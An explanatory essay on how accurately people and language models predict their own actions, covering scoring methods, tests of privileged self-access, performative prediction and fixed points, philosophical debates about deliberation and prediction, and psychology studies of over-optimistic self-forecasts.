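# How well people and language models predict their own actions, and whether self-prediction changes them

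## What self-prediction is and how it is scored

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of what it will do, or of what it would do in a described situation. Psychologists study it in people by collecting a forecast and later checking what the person did. More recently, researchers have begun studying it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers cannot test these models in every situation where people will use them, so they would like to know whether the models' self-predictions are reliable in the untested ones. For both people and models, researchers study how accurate the forecasts are and whether making a forecast changes what the agent then does.

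People can be sincere and confident when they predict their own actions, and still be wrong. For example, Marta tells her partner on Sunday evening that from now on she will take the stairs at work instead of the lift. She means it, and would bet money on it. By Friday afternoon she has taken the lift on most of her trips.

"I'll take the stairs" can express a prediction or an intention. Read as a prediction, it is a claim about next week, and the evidence for it would be facts such as how often she took the stairs last month. Read as an intention, it is a commitment to act, and what supports it is a reason for climbing stairs, such as her health. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, used the sentence "I am going to fail in this exam", which is normally a gloomy estimate, though somebody planning to fail on purpose could announce the plan in the same words. That is why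 grammar cannot separate the two uses, as *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* points out. (Philosophers also speak of the intention with which someone is already acting, and of doing a thing intentionally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Self-prediction research mostly concerns intention for the future.)

Marta can hold the intention while having good evidence that she will not carry it out, perhaps because she has made the same resolution three times before. It is harder to say how far a person must believe they will do something in order to intend it. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* records a widely held view that intending to act requires meeting some belief condition as well as having a motive. If the condition were as strong as "she believes that she will do it", every intention would include a self-prediction. The studies of forecasts depend only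 on the weaker point that a person's commitment can differ from what the evidence suggests they will do.

Marta may wish to be someone who takes the stairs without having decided to do anything about it.

An explanation is a claim about the cause of something already done, as when she says on Friday that she took the lift because her laptop was heavy. In the classic study of such claims, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying a plausible theory of what causes such choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the causes of a decision are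 the wrong target, and that not knowing them does not show that people cannot observe the deciding itself.

All of these statements are self-reports, which are anything an agent says about its own behaviour, preferences or inner states. A self-report may draw on a self-model, which is whatever the agent represents about itself and uses to report, predict or plan. Researchers can read the report, but they have to infer the self-model. Self-predictions are convenient for this because researchers can check them against the measured behaviour, which is what the agent did when someone observed or sampled it.

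### Level and ordering

If Marta had put her chance of taking the stairs at 70% and then took the lift on Monday, her forecast could still be a good one, so scoring requires many occasions or many people. Suppose her meetings take her from the ground floor to each of five upper floors, and a colleague logs a hundred trips to each. The table below uses invented data to compare how often she took the stairs to each floor with three forecasts she might have made.

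| Climb | Measured: took the stairs | "Resolute" forecast | "Exercise" forecast | Flat forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 floor | 50% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 floors | 40% | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 floors | 30% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 floors | 20% | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 floors | 10% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The resolute forecast puts the climbs in the right order, which shows that Marta knows which ones discourage her most. But it is 50 points too high on every line. A building manager could safely use it to decide where a poster encouraging people to walk is most needed, but would make a bad mistake by using it to decide how much lift capacity people like Marta need.

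In the exercise forecast, Marta imagines that she skips the stairs for short climbs, which hardly seem worth it, and takes them for long ones, which count as a workout. On average she predicts a 30% chance of taking the stairs, and she does take them 30% of the time, but more often for short climbs than for long ones.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of twelve language models on nine behavioural evaluations, score these two failures separately. For level they use the signed bias,

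(1/C) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the measured rate in situation i, ŷᵢ is the forecast for that situation and C is the number of situations. The resolute forecast has a bias of +50 percentage points and the exercise forecast a bias of zero. For ordering they use the Pearson correlation r between forecasts and measured rates, which is +1 when the forecasts rise in a straight line with the rates and −1 when they fall in a straight line. The resolute forecast gets +1 and the exercise forecast −1. Adding 50 points to every forecast leaves r untouched, which is why a correlation on its own can hide a huge error of level. (Strictly, r also responds to uneven spacing. Blandfort and Pawar reached the same conclusions with a rank correlation, which uses the order alone.)

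A third measure, the mean absolute error, averages the size of the misses and ignores their direction, so it mixes level and ordering. The flat forecast has the smallest error, 12 points, compared with 24 for the exercise forecast and 50 for the resolute one, even though it contains no information about which climbs Marta avoids. Its correlation is undefined because it never varies, and Blandfort and Pawar count the correlation as zero in such cases.

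Studies of people usually rank different people instead of different situations, since each person votes in a given election at most once. In *The paradox of knowing*, the psychologist David Dunning (2013) raises the possibility that students who overstate their chance of voting or giving to charity might still know more than their peers about who will and who won't. A correlation across people shows whether forecasts separate those who are likely to act from those who aren't, but not whether any one person knows how their own behavior changes from one situation to another.

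### Why the forecast has to beat an outsider

A stranger would have produced the same perfect ordering as Marta, because nearly everyone knows that people prefer the lift for longer climbs. Her accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that she consulted anything about herself.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed crediting people with awareness of an influence on them only when their reports are more accurate than those of observers who have a general description of the case. In one experiment they describe, women read a job applicant's file and then stated how particular details had affected their judgement of her intelligence. Their statements correlated .94 with the true effects, which the experimenters measured by varying those details. Observers who had only short summaries of the details reached .98, so the women's accuracy does not suggest that they had observed how they made their judgements.

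An outside view is a forecast made from how similar agents have behaved, without asking the agent concerned. For Marta, it might be the average rate at which her colleagues take the stairs to each floor. Such a forecast often gets the overall rate right because her colleagues' figures already reflect the heavy bags and late meetings that Marta leaves out of her resolution. Her own record also helps. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found it useful for people to consider their personal base rate, which is how often they had done such a thing before. But this gives Marta no advantage over the colleague who kept the log, or anyone else who has it, because they can use the same numbers.

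Another control is the generic-subject question, which asks the agent about people, or AI agents, in general instead of about "you". The agent has the same information in both cases, and only the subject of the question changes. For example, a researcher could ask Marta how often people in her building take the stairs to each floor, then compare her answer with her own measured rates. If that answer fits her rates as well as her answer about herself does, her self-prediction shows nothing beyond her general knowledge of people. The difference in level between the two answers also shows how much she flatters herself merely because the question is about her. Blandfort and Pawar build their tests of language models around this change of subject, using "capable AI agents in general" as the generic subject.

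If the agent beat all of these controls, the remaining explanation would be privileged access, which is information that an agent has about itself and that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The idea comes from philosophy. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises the orthodox account, in which people know their own mental states directly, while everyone else has to infer them from what they can observe and may get them wrong. Other philosophers and psychologists play down this advantage.

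People probably do have some privileged insight into themselves, but only in certain areas. The National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) presents a model in which people know better than others how anxious or optimistic they are, while others who know them well are better judges of overt behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. Dunning likewise holds that people have privileged insight into the doubts and ambivalence they don't show. Self-predictions are forecasts of overt behaviour, where one would expect this advantage to be smallest.

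Outpredicting an outsider is stronger evidence of privileged access when the outsider is better equipped. Nisbett and Wilson's observers had only a bare description. In the standard test for language models, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it, the outsider is a second model that researchers train on identical data about the first model's behaviour. To pass, the first model must predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

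*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. A process counts as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with equal or less computation. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, and the patient wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but the report isn't introspection under this definition because anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer.

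Even a real advantage over an outsider does not show how the prediction was made. A language model might answer a question about its own reply by working out the reply internally and reading the requested property off the result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that this would count as privileged access, since an observer cannot recover the simulated reply from the question alone, but notes that the model need not represent its own processing to do it. The distinction may not matter much for forecasting behaviour, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to treat the forecast as a sign of wider self-knowledge. Whether models have even this limited kind of access is unsettled, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results so far mixed.

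### Asking a language model about itself

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. It usually writes an answer by drawing one piece at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers therefore run the same prompt many times and count how often a behaviour occurs. When asked about itself, the model generates its answer in the same way. It has no record of its other runs unless someone puts one in the prompt. It may instead draw on what people have written about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar point out that training supplies plenty of such text but, in their view, does not reward the model for tracking its own tendencies.

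In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, a short programming exercise and sampled five solutions. One of the five called a built-in function from a specified list, a rate of 0.20. In a separate query, they asked the model for the probability that its code would call one, and it answered 0.92. The reasoning with that answer included the alternative approach used in the other four samples but treated it as rare.

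Their scoring rule, one minus the squared error, gives this forecast about 0.48 out of 1, which makes it look better than it is. Raw scores also mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a certain kind of edit to the prompt changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts no change scores 0.95 without identifying any of the cases where its answer changes. Zeng and colleagues therefore report skill, the improvement over a baseline that uses only the overall distribution of the model's behaviour, such as its most common outcome or its average rate. Positive skill means that the model's predictions carry information about individual cases. It does not establish privileged access, because, as Zeng and colleagues state, the information could come from cues in the prompt or from general knowledge of how language models behave.

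Sampling adds noise of its own. A feature that truly appears in half of a model's answers will turn up in one or none of five samples nearly one time in five. Even a perfect forecaster would then seem to miss. Blandfort and Pawar handle this by estimating a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could reach given the noise in the measured rates. They also ask how much there was for the model to know about itself in the first place, and estimate that share as

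1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.90 and c is 0.95, the share is about 0.10. Nearly everything predictable about the model's behaviour is then common to models in general, and a failure to beat the outside view is weak evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge. The estimate is an upper bound, since some of what is peculiar to a model may be stable and still be nothing that the model could ever report.

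## Theory: how a prediction about oneself can change the action predicted

The scores described so far leave out any effect of Marta's forecast on her behaviour. But if she predicts on Sunday that she will take the stairs on only 30% of her trips, she may feel ashamed and climb more often, or decide that there is little point in trying. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the theory of such effects to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast influences the outcome it predicts and so invalidates itself. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani offered a formal counter-argument in 1954. They called a prediction public if it can alter events and private if it can't. A self-prediction is public in this sense whenever it influences the agent's decision, even if nobody else hears it.

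### An agent that does the opposite

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy, and a test subject called Bob. When Bob sees the predicted probability that he will do something, he does it if the probability is below 50% and doesn't if it is 50% or higher. The machine is still 99% accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its output. But when the researchers ask it what Bob will do after they show him its answer, every possible answer is wrong. The same problem could arise without the machine if Bob were good at forecasting his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of whatever he finally forecast.

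Askell shows that the puzzle rests on three assumptions:

- Prediction: there is a process that always produces an accurate prediction of what any process will do.
- Rebellion: there is a process that, when it receives a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: someone actually runs the second process with the first one's output as its input.

The three assumptions cannot all be true. Dropping Co-implementation would mean that the machine breaks down or prints nonsense every time somebody tries the experiment, and there is no reason to expect that. Rebellion is hard to drop because a few lines of code could follow Bob's rule: read the number, compare it with 50, and do the opposite of what it predicts. We therefore have to drop the word "always" from Prediction. Computer scientists give up the corresponding assumption in the halting problem, where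 the proof shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

Askell allows that self-prediction could be a special case. Once Bob has decided what to do, he may be unable to avoid predicting it correctly before he acts, in which case he cannot defy every prediction he makes. He would still prove wrong the earlier prediction he consulted while deciding.

Keeping a prediction secret does not always stop the agent from defying it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an agent who wants to prove a predictor wrong, knows what data the predictor has and can do the same calculation. He can therefore work out the prediction and do something else. If he has two options, this defeats any definite prediction that the data yield, whereas tossing a coin would defeat it only half the time. Scriven accepts that the choice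 has a cause and that an observer could explain it afterwards, but nobody can infer it beforehand from information that the agent also has. Prediction can still succeed if the predictor knows something the agent doesn't or the agent never suspects a prediction. This is the reverse of privileged access, because the outsider can predict the agent in a way that the agent, who has to consult the prediction, cannot.

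### Forecasts that stay true

Suppose Marta forecasts that she will take the stairs with probability p, and her actual chance of taking them, f(p), shifts gradually with her forecast. A fixed point is a forecast that remains accurate after she responds to it, so that f(p) = p. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that at least one such forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts in the same year.

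Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a graph that plots the resulting chance against the forecast, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0, because a chance cannot be negative, and ends on or below it at a forecast of 1, because a chance cannot exceed 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast equals the chance it produces.

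If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p and Marta forecasts 0.9, her chance of climbing becomes 0.3 + 0.36 = 0.66. Her forecast was too high, but it also raised her chance of climbing, which made the error smaller. If she now forecasts 0.66, her chance becomes 0.564, and two more revisions bring it to about 0.526 and 0.510. Each revision leaves 40% of the distance to 0.5, the solution of p = 0.3 + 0.4p. If she had started at 0.1, her forecasts would have risen towards 0.5, through 0.34 and 0.436.

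*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a general version of this rule, in which the chance after a forecast p is

αp + (1 − α)q,

where q is the chance without any influence from the forecast and α is the strength of the pull. Marta's rule has α = 0.4 and q = 0.5. Unless α is 1, the only fixed point is q itself. An agent of this kind can state the chance it would have had anyway and be right, even though stating it has an effect.

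Other rules behave less conveniently.

| Chance of acting after forecast p | Fixed points | Repeated revision from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.4p | 0.5 | 0.66, 0.564, 0.526, and on towards 0.5 |
| 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, without end |
| Bob: 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | 0, 1, 0, without end |
| 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.972, 0.998, and on towards 1 |

The rule 1 − p would fit someone who relaxes as soon as she expects to do well. A true forecast exists, but she won't find it by correcting her last one. Revision is sure to settle down if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in behaviour, by at least some fixed proportion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar theorem for machine-learning models that developers retrain on data which the previous version has influenced: the process converges on one stable model if the data respond weakly enough.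 (Fine-tuning a language model to predict itself raises the same difficulty, since the training can also alter the behaviour in question.)

Bob has no fixed point because his graph jumps over the diagonal. If his chance of acting instead fell smoothly from 1 to 0 between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, a forecast of 0.5 would be true, but only because Bob would then be deciding by coin toss. Askell's argument explicitly excludes agents who decide by chance. For the agents she considers, f can only be 0 or 1, so it is continuous only if it is constant. The fixed-point theorem therefore doesn't refute the rebellion argument. Scriven thought a contrarian could defeat statistical forecasts just as easily, by acting (100 − r)% of the time whenever the forecast was r%. This is the second rule in the table, and it fails when r is 50 because the contrarian then acts exactly as often as forecast.

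A forecaster facing the original Bob can do a little better by randomising. Suppose it shows him 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability each day. He acts after the first and refuses after the second, so he acts on half the days, and the forecasts also average one half. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a more general result: a forecaster can learn randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, across a chosen set of statistical tests, even if the response to a forecast has jumps. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can meet this standard while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The forecasts for Bob are an example, since each one is on the wrong side of one half.

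The last rule in the table describes someone who performs better when she is more confident. If she first puts her chance of acting at 0.6, repeated revision raises it to 0.648, then 0.716, and eventually nearly 1. If she starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.352, then 0.284, and eventually nearly 0. Two people with the same dispositions could therefore make opposite forecasts and both be right. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) makes a similar point about artificial forecasters: under this kind of revision, the fixed point that an honest forecaster reaches depends on arbitrary factors such as its starting forecast.

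A forecaster that cares only about its score has a reason to prefer forecasts of 0 or 1. A forecast of 1 that comes true has no error, while a forecast of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, even if it is honest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which improves the score by predicting behaviour more accurately, from steering, which improves it by changing behaviour to match the forecast. For a person, steering may just mean keeping her word. But it makes self-prediction studies harder to interpret, because agreement between forecast and behaviour could come from either learning or steering.

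Even where a fixed point exists, the agent may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the audience will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Marta's response function is how she reacts to her own forecasts, which she may know even less well than how often she takes the lift. She could learn it by trial and error, but each revision would take a week or so.

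### Whether to predict one's own choices

White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* describes a friend who has just come into a large sum of money. When you ask what he will do with it, he says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that savings or home repairs would be better, but says he is only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same.

His prediction may well be accurate, but he seems wrong to speculate about something that is his to decide. White connects this with what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, a refusal to take responsibility for oneself and one's actions. A related tradition, going back to Kant, separates the standpoint of an observer, who asks what a person will do, from that of the agent, who asks what to do. On the strictest version, you cannot properly take both standpoints at once. The philosopher Berislav Marušić, whose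 argument White discusses, uses the term "epistemic evasion" for settling a question by evidence when you should settle it by deciding.

Isaac Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) gives a more technical argument that people shouldn't assign probabilities to their options while choosing between them. It assumes that a person's probabilities show in the bets they would accept. Suppose Marta is choosing between the stairs and the lift, and prefers the stairs. Someone offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she climbs. She would pay any price up to £10, because she can buy the ticket and then climb. If the highest price she would pay measures her probability, she is certain that she will climb. The lift is then no longer a serious possibility and she has nothing left to choose, which is the result Levi wants to avoid.

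Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that being willing to buy the ticket and climb is different from being willing to buy the ticket on its own. If Marta has any doubt that she will climb, paying nearly £10 for the ticket is a bad idea. Levi answers that both acts are hers to choose while she deliberates, so she never faces the ticket on its own. Even if he is right, the argument seems to show only that bets are a poor way to measure beliefs about something the bettor controls, not that there is no belief to measure. Levi also claims less than his slogan suggests, since he says only that assigning such probabilities is useless for deciding and accepts that it need not be incoherent.

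In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek thinks it is obvious that people can have probabilities for their own actions while deciding what to do. While choosing a wine, you can judge that you are more likely to order red than to order red followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. If a university raises its job offer by $10,000 while you are still weighing it up, your probability of accepting rises. Banning these probabilities would also rule out probabilities for events that depend on the action. Suppose Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he is not allowed a probability for going to Iraq, he is not allowed one for her worrying either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses this kind of connection in a mathematical theory of artificial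 agents that predict their own actions together with what they will perceive, so that evidence about either bears on the other. Katia Vavova's reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), argues that he never considers the most plausible version of the thesis he attacks.

The claim that such probabilities are useless is more persuasive. White accepts it for the choice a person is making now. If you are lying in bed wondering whether to get up, the thought that you will probably stay there is no reason to do either. The philosopher James Joyce calls it a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". Askell points out an exception. Bob enjoys defying predictions, so he has a reason to care what he expects himself to do.

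None of this applies to predictions about later choices, which Levi himself permits. In White's main example, it would be nice to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but your conversations usually go badly and you will probably end up saying something cruel. You could email her instead. With invented values of 10 for a kind call, −20 for a cruel one and 2 for an email, the expected value of calling is 10 − 30q, where q is your chance of being cruel. Calling is better than emailing only if q is below about 27%. If you think q is 10% when it is really 50%, you will call when you should have emailed, and refusing to predict would not protect you from that mistake.

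Marušić's argument implies that she evades responsibility by emailing, because she treats her own words as if they were not up to her. White replies that she only recognises that a resolution made before the call cannot settle what she will say, because she may abandon it once the call begins. She can recognise this and still accept that she would be to blame for whatever she said.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, argues against the idea of separate standpoints using cases where nothing has gone wrong. Suppose your best friend is certain that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement so completely that you are certain too. You still haven't decided. As you come to see the reasons for adopting, you don't need to forget her prediction, and your confidence in it may even grow. Hieronymi explains this by distinguishing what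 is certain from what is beyond one's influence. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, the outcome is uncertain, but you may be unable to affect it. The adoption is certain, but it depends entirely on your decision. Whether you will adopt and whether to adopt are different questions that call for different reasons, and one person can consider both without changing standpoint.

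Self-prediction can still serve as an excuse. In White's example, Pierre has heard a friend's embarrassing secret and knows he is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that since he will almost certainly betray her eventually, he may as well do it today, when it will impress the popular crowd. His forecast may be accurate, but White argues that he is acting on a consideration, his popularity, that he would have had to set aside if he were a loyal friend. The woman who sends an email, by contrast, acts to spare her mother's feelings, which a better-tempered daughter would also care about. White therefore proposes that an expected failure can justify a second-best plan only through reasons that don't compete with the best plan. Hieronymi's limit is slightly different. She says the reasons should be ones you would want to act on if you could count on yourself. Both would accept Pierre telling the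 secret now if he did so because he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do more damage.

The friend with the windfall could use his prediction well. He could hand the money to his sister, or lock it in an account, for the same reason that makes saving better than gambling. If he shrugs and waits to see himself at the track, he pretends that a prediction can take the place of a decision, and this is one of the two things that Hieronymi thinks Sartre's charge properly covers. (The other is the reverse mistake, made by Sartre's gambler, who hopes that deciding once to stop will settle the future without any further effort from him.)

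### Self-control and weakness of will

A forecast of later choices can also change what is worth doing today. The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of self-control on this idea in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He starts from evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward of size A at a delay of D is worth roughly A/(1 + kD) now, where k measures impatience. As the delay grows, the value falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

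Suppose the lift gives Marta comfort worth 5 immediately, the stairs give her a benefit worth 10 two days later, and k is 1 per day. Ten days in advance, she values the stairs at 0.77 and the lift at 0.45. When she reaches the lift doors, she values the stairs at 3.3 and the lift at 5. If she considers each trip separately, she will plan to take the stairs every time but end up taking the lift.

Now suppose she treats today's choice as a sign of what she will do on each of the following nine days. At today's discounted values, the stairs are worth a total of 16.0 over all ten days and the lift 14.6, so climbing is the better choice. Today, the stairs are worth 1.7 less to her than the lift, but climbing on all of the next nine days is worth 3.1 more to her now than taking the lift on those days. With these invented figures, she has a reason to climb today even if that doesn't guarantee she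 will climb later, as long as it raises her chance of climbing on each later day by more than about 55 percentage points.

When Marta lapses, she misses one climb and also becomes less confident that she will make the rest. This explains the appeal of excuses. If she can tell herself that Friday doesn't count because her laptop was heavy, she can take the lift and still expect to climb the stairs on other days. It also explains why hopelessness is so destructive. Someone who expects to fail next week whatever she does today gains nothing by holding out.

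In Ainslie's account, today's climb affects next week's choices if the later Marta looks back at her record when she decides whether the effort is worthwhile, because the record changes her forecast. High confidence and low confidence could then each sustain themselves, as in the last rule of the table. If she doesn't look back, today's choice is only evidence about later ones, and climbing to obtain good evidence won't change them. Whether a particular person's record influences her that much is an empirical question.

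*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that weakness of will, or akrasia, is a failure to predict oneself, and should not exist in anyone who can do so well enough. It reasons that an agent with a sufficiently good model of its own thinking would carry out its deliberation in the course of predicting the outcome, so predicting and deciding would be the same process. When there are several fixed points, such as believing oneself competent and believing oneself incompetent, the post recommends choosing the most productive one.

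A commenter objects that people can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. Another describes a person as two agents, one that makes plans and one that likes lying in bed and at least partly controls the body. On this view, predicting what the two agents will do doesn't prevent it.

The objection is right. Marta could predict that she will take the stairs to the fifth floor on 10% of her trips, do exactly that, and think during each of the remaining trips that she should be taking the stairs. She would still be weak-willed, even though her forecast was perfect. Hieronymi likewise regards such lapses as ordinary weakness of will, "no more puzzling for having been entirely predictable". The post's author replies in the comments that akrasia (weakness of will) is part of the world, and that failing to work around it is a failure of knowledge. This is fair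 when there is a way to do that, such as arranging to walk up with a colleague. But if Marta doesn't know of one, or can't bring herself to use it, predicting the lapse more accurately won't make her take the stairs.

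## Studies that compare people's forecasts with what they then did

Psychologists have asked people whether they will vote, give to charity or finish a job, and later checked whether they did. They usually find that fewer people did so than said they would.

Most people believe they are more likely than their peers to do kind or generous things. In *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked whether people are too cynical about others or think too well of themselves. Answering that requires comparing people's predictions about themselves and about others with how many people did the kind thing when they had the chance.

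### Flowers, votes and a game

Students at Cornell University hold an annual daffodil sale for the American Cancer Society. *Science Behind 'Holier-Than-Thou'* (Dye, 2010) describes how Epley asked about 250 students in a classroom, roughly a month before the sale, whether they would buy a daffodil. A couple of days after the sale, the researchers asked the same students whether they had.

Dunning gives the figures for this and two other studies. In one, students in a large psychology class said whether they would vote in a coming US presidential election. Each then gave another student some relevant facts about themselves, such as their interest in the election, and the other student predicted whether that person would vote. The other study used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

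| Situation | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What happened | Error about oneself | Error about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | +40 | +13 |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% | +29 | +6 |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% | +23 | +3 |

All three of the students' forecasts for others were slightly too high, so the students were not too cynical about one another. With the daffodils, they put themselves 27 points above their peers because their forecast was 40 points too high for themselves and only 13 points too high for others.

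Accounts of the voting research differ. Dye reports that 84% of participants expected to vote in a November national election, that they expected 67% of their peers to vote, and that 68% did. On those figures they were 16 points too optimistic about themselves and one point too pessimistic about everyone else. (Dunning credits the voting study in the table to the 2000 paper, but Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, cite a 2006 paper by Epley and Dunning for voting.)

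The table may make individual students look more mistaken than they were. A student who thinks she has a 60% chance of buying a daffodil will presumably say yes if asked whether she will buy one. If 83% of a class correctly judge their chances to be 60%, about half the class will buy a daffodil without anyone having made a mistake. Forecasts of the percentage of other students who will buy one don't have this problem. A fairer test would ask people for the probability that they will act, as several of the studies below do.

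Peers predicted which students would vote about as well as the students did. Dunning reports that in one of the voting studies, people's forecasts about themselves correlated .51 with what they did, while forecasts by peers who had only five pieces of information about each person's view of the election correlated .48. Helzer and Dunning (2012), in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, also found that the two kinds of forecast correlated equally well with later outcomes, and that peers avoided much of the over-optimism. People who know the forecaster well sometimes predict even better. Roommates and parents, for example, are better than students at predicting how long a student's romance will last.

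*Predicting whether you are going to vote* (Bownds, 2016) reproduces an abstract describing two studies, with 4,463 and 3,064 participants, in which campaign callers asked citizens whether they would vote. Most of those who said they would vote did not. In the first study, the callers also rated how likely each person was to vote. Among people who said they would vote, those rated "100% likely" turned out at twice the rate of those rated unlikely, and the second study replicated this result. The callers evidently noticed something that the yes-or-no answers left out, but they didn't necessarily know more than the citizens, who might have revealed the same doubts if asked for a probability.

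Epley and Dunning's last two studies partly explain the students' errors. Participants readily used base rates, meaning how often people in general do something, to predict what others would do, but were unwilling to use them to predict their own behavior.

### Forecasting from intentions

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in 2006 that people who ignore the base rate start instead from how strongly they intend to act. Poon and colleagues explain that people can easily judge the strength of a present intention but find it hard to judge their chance of carrying it out, so they base their estimate of that chance largely on the intention's strength. They may then adjust for other influences, but not by enough. Intentions are evidence, since people with stronger intentions do act more often, but people give them too much weight.

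In Koehler and Poon's first study, students forecast whether they would give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. Only 20% gave blood. The forecasts followed the strength of the students' intentions very closely, but the students' chance of donating rose less steeply with the strength of their intentions.

In another of their experiments, participants estimated the chance that they would take part in a web survey for a student's research project. Some read that their help was crucial, and others that it was helpful. The word "crucial" strengthened people's intentions and raised their forecasts, but had relatively little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey began had little effect on the forecasts but a substantial effect on participation. Similarly, a talk about heart disease might raise Marta's forecast more than it increases her stair climbing, while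 a sign by the lift doors might mainly affect her climbing.

Dunning describes a study of household budgets by Koehler, White and John (2011) in which people underestimated how much practical help would benefit them. The researchers offered participants a service that gave them tips on saving and monitored their finances. Participants thought it would make almost no difference to whether they met their own budget goals, because they believed this depended on how much they intended to save. Other participants, who judged the service's effect on people in general, estimated that it would make people 17% more likely to succeed. Participants randomly assigned to the service were about 11% more likely to succeed.

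### Barriers that people can foresee

Someone might rely too much on an intention because she doesn't think about what could get in the way, or because she thinks about it and plays it down. She might also judge the barriers fairly but still treat her intention as better evidence than it is. Poon and colleagues tested these explanations in three studies.

In the first study, an experimenter stopped shoppers outside a large hardware store who had bought supplies for a home or garden project. The shoppers estimated the probability that they would finish the project within 30 days. Among the 130 people the researchers reached again, the average forecast was 92%, and 75% said they had finished. Of the 87 people who had put their chances at 100%, 13 had not finished.

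In the second study, a telephone survey, adults in Ontario each named a household project or leisure activity that they had not started but hoped to complete in the next three months. The 266 people who also answered the follow-up call had put their chance of completing it at 67% on average, and 31% had done so. They gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so the gap can't be explained by people rounding a 60% chance up to a yes. People over 40 overestimated their chances by 38 percentage points and younger people by 33, so the older group's greater experience of their own plans had not made them more realistic.

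In both studies, some participants rated likely barriers before making a forecast and others rated them afterwards. The barriers included obstacles in the task itself, such as running out of paint, and other demands on their time. If people simply forget about barriers, rating them first should lower the forecast. In the hardware store, forecasts averaged 89% for people who rated the barriers first and 92% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the telephone survey, people who rated the barriers first were slightly more optimistic, at 69% compared with 64%. That difference could also be due to chance, but the result is compatible with a reduction of at most about two points.

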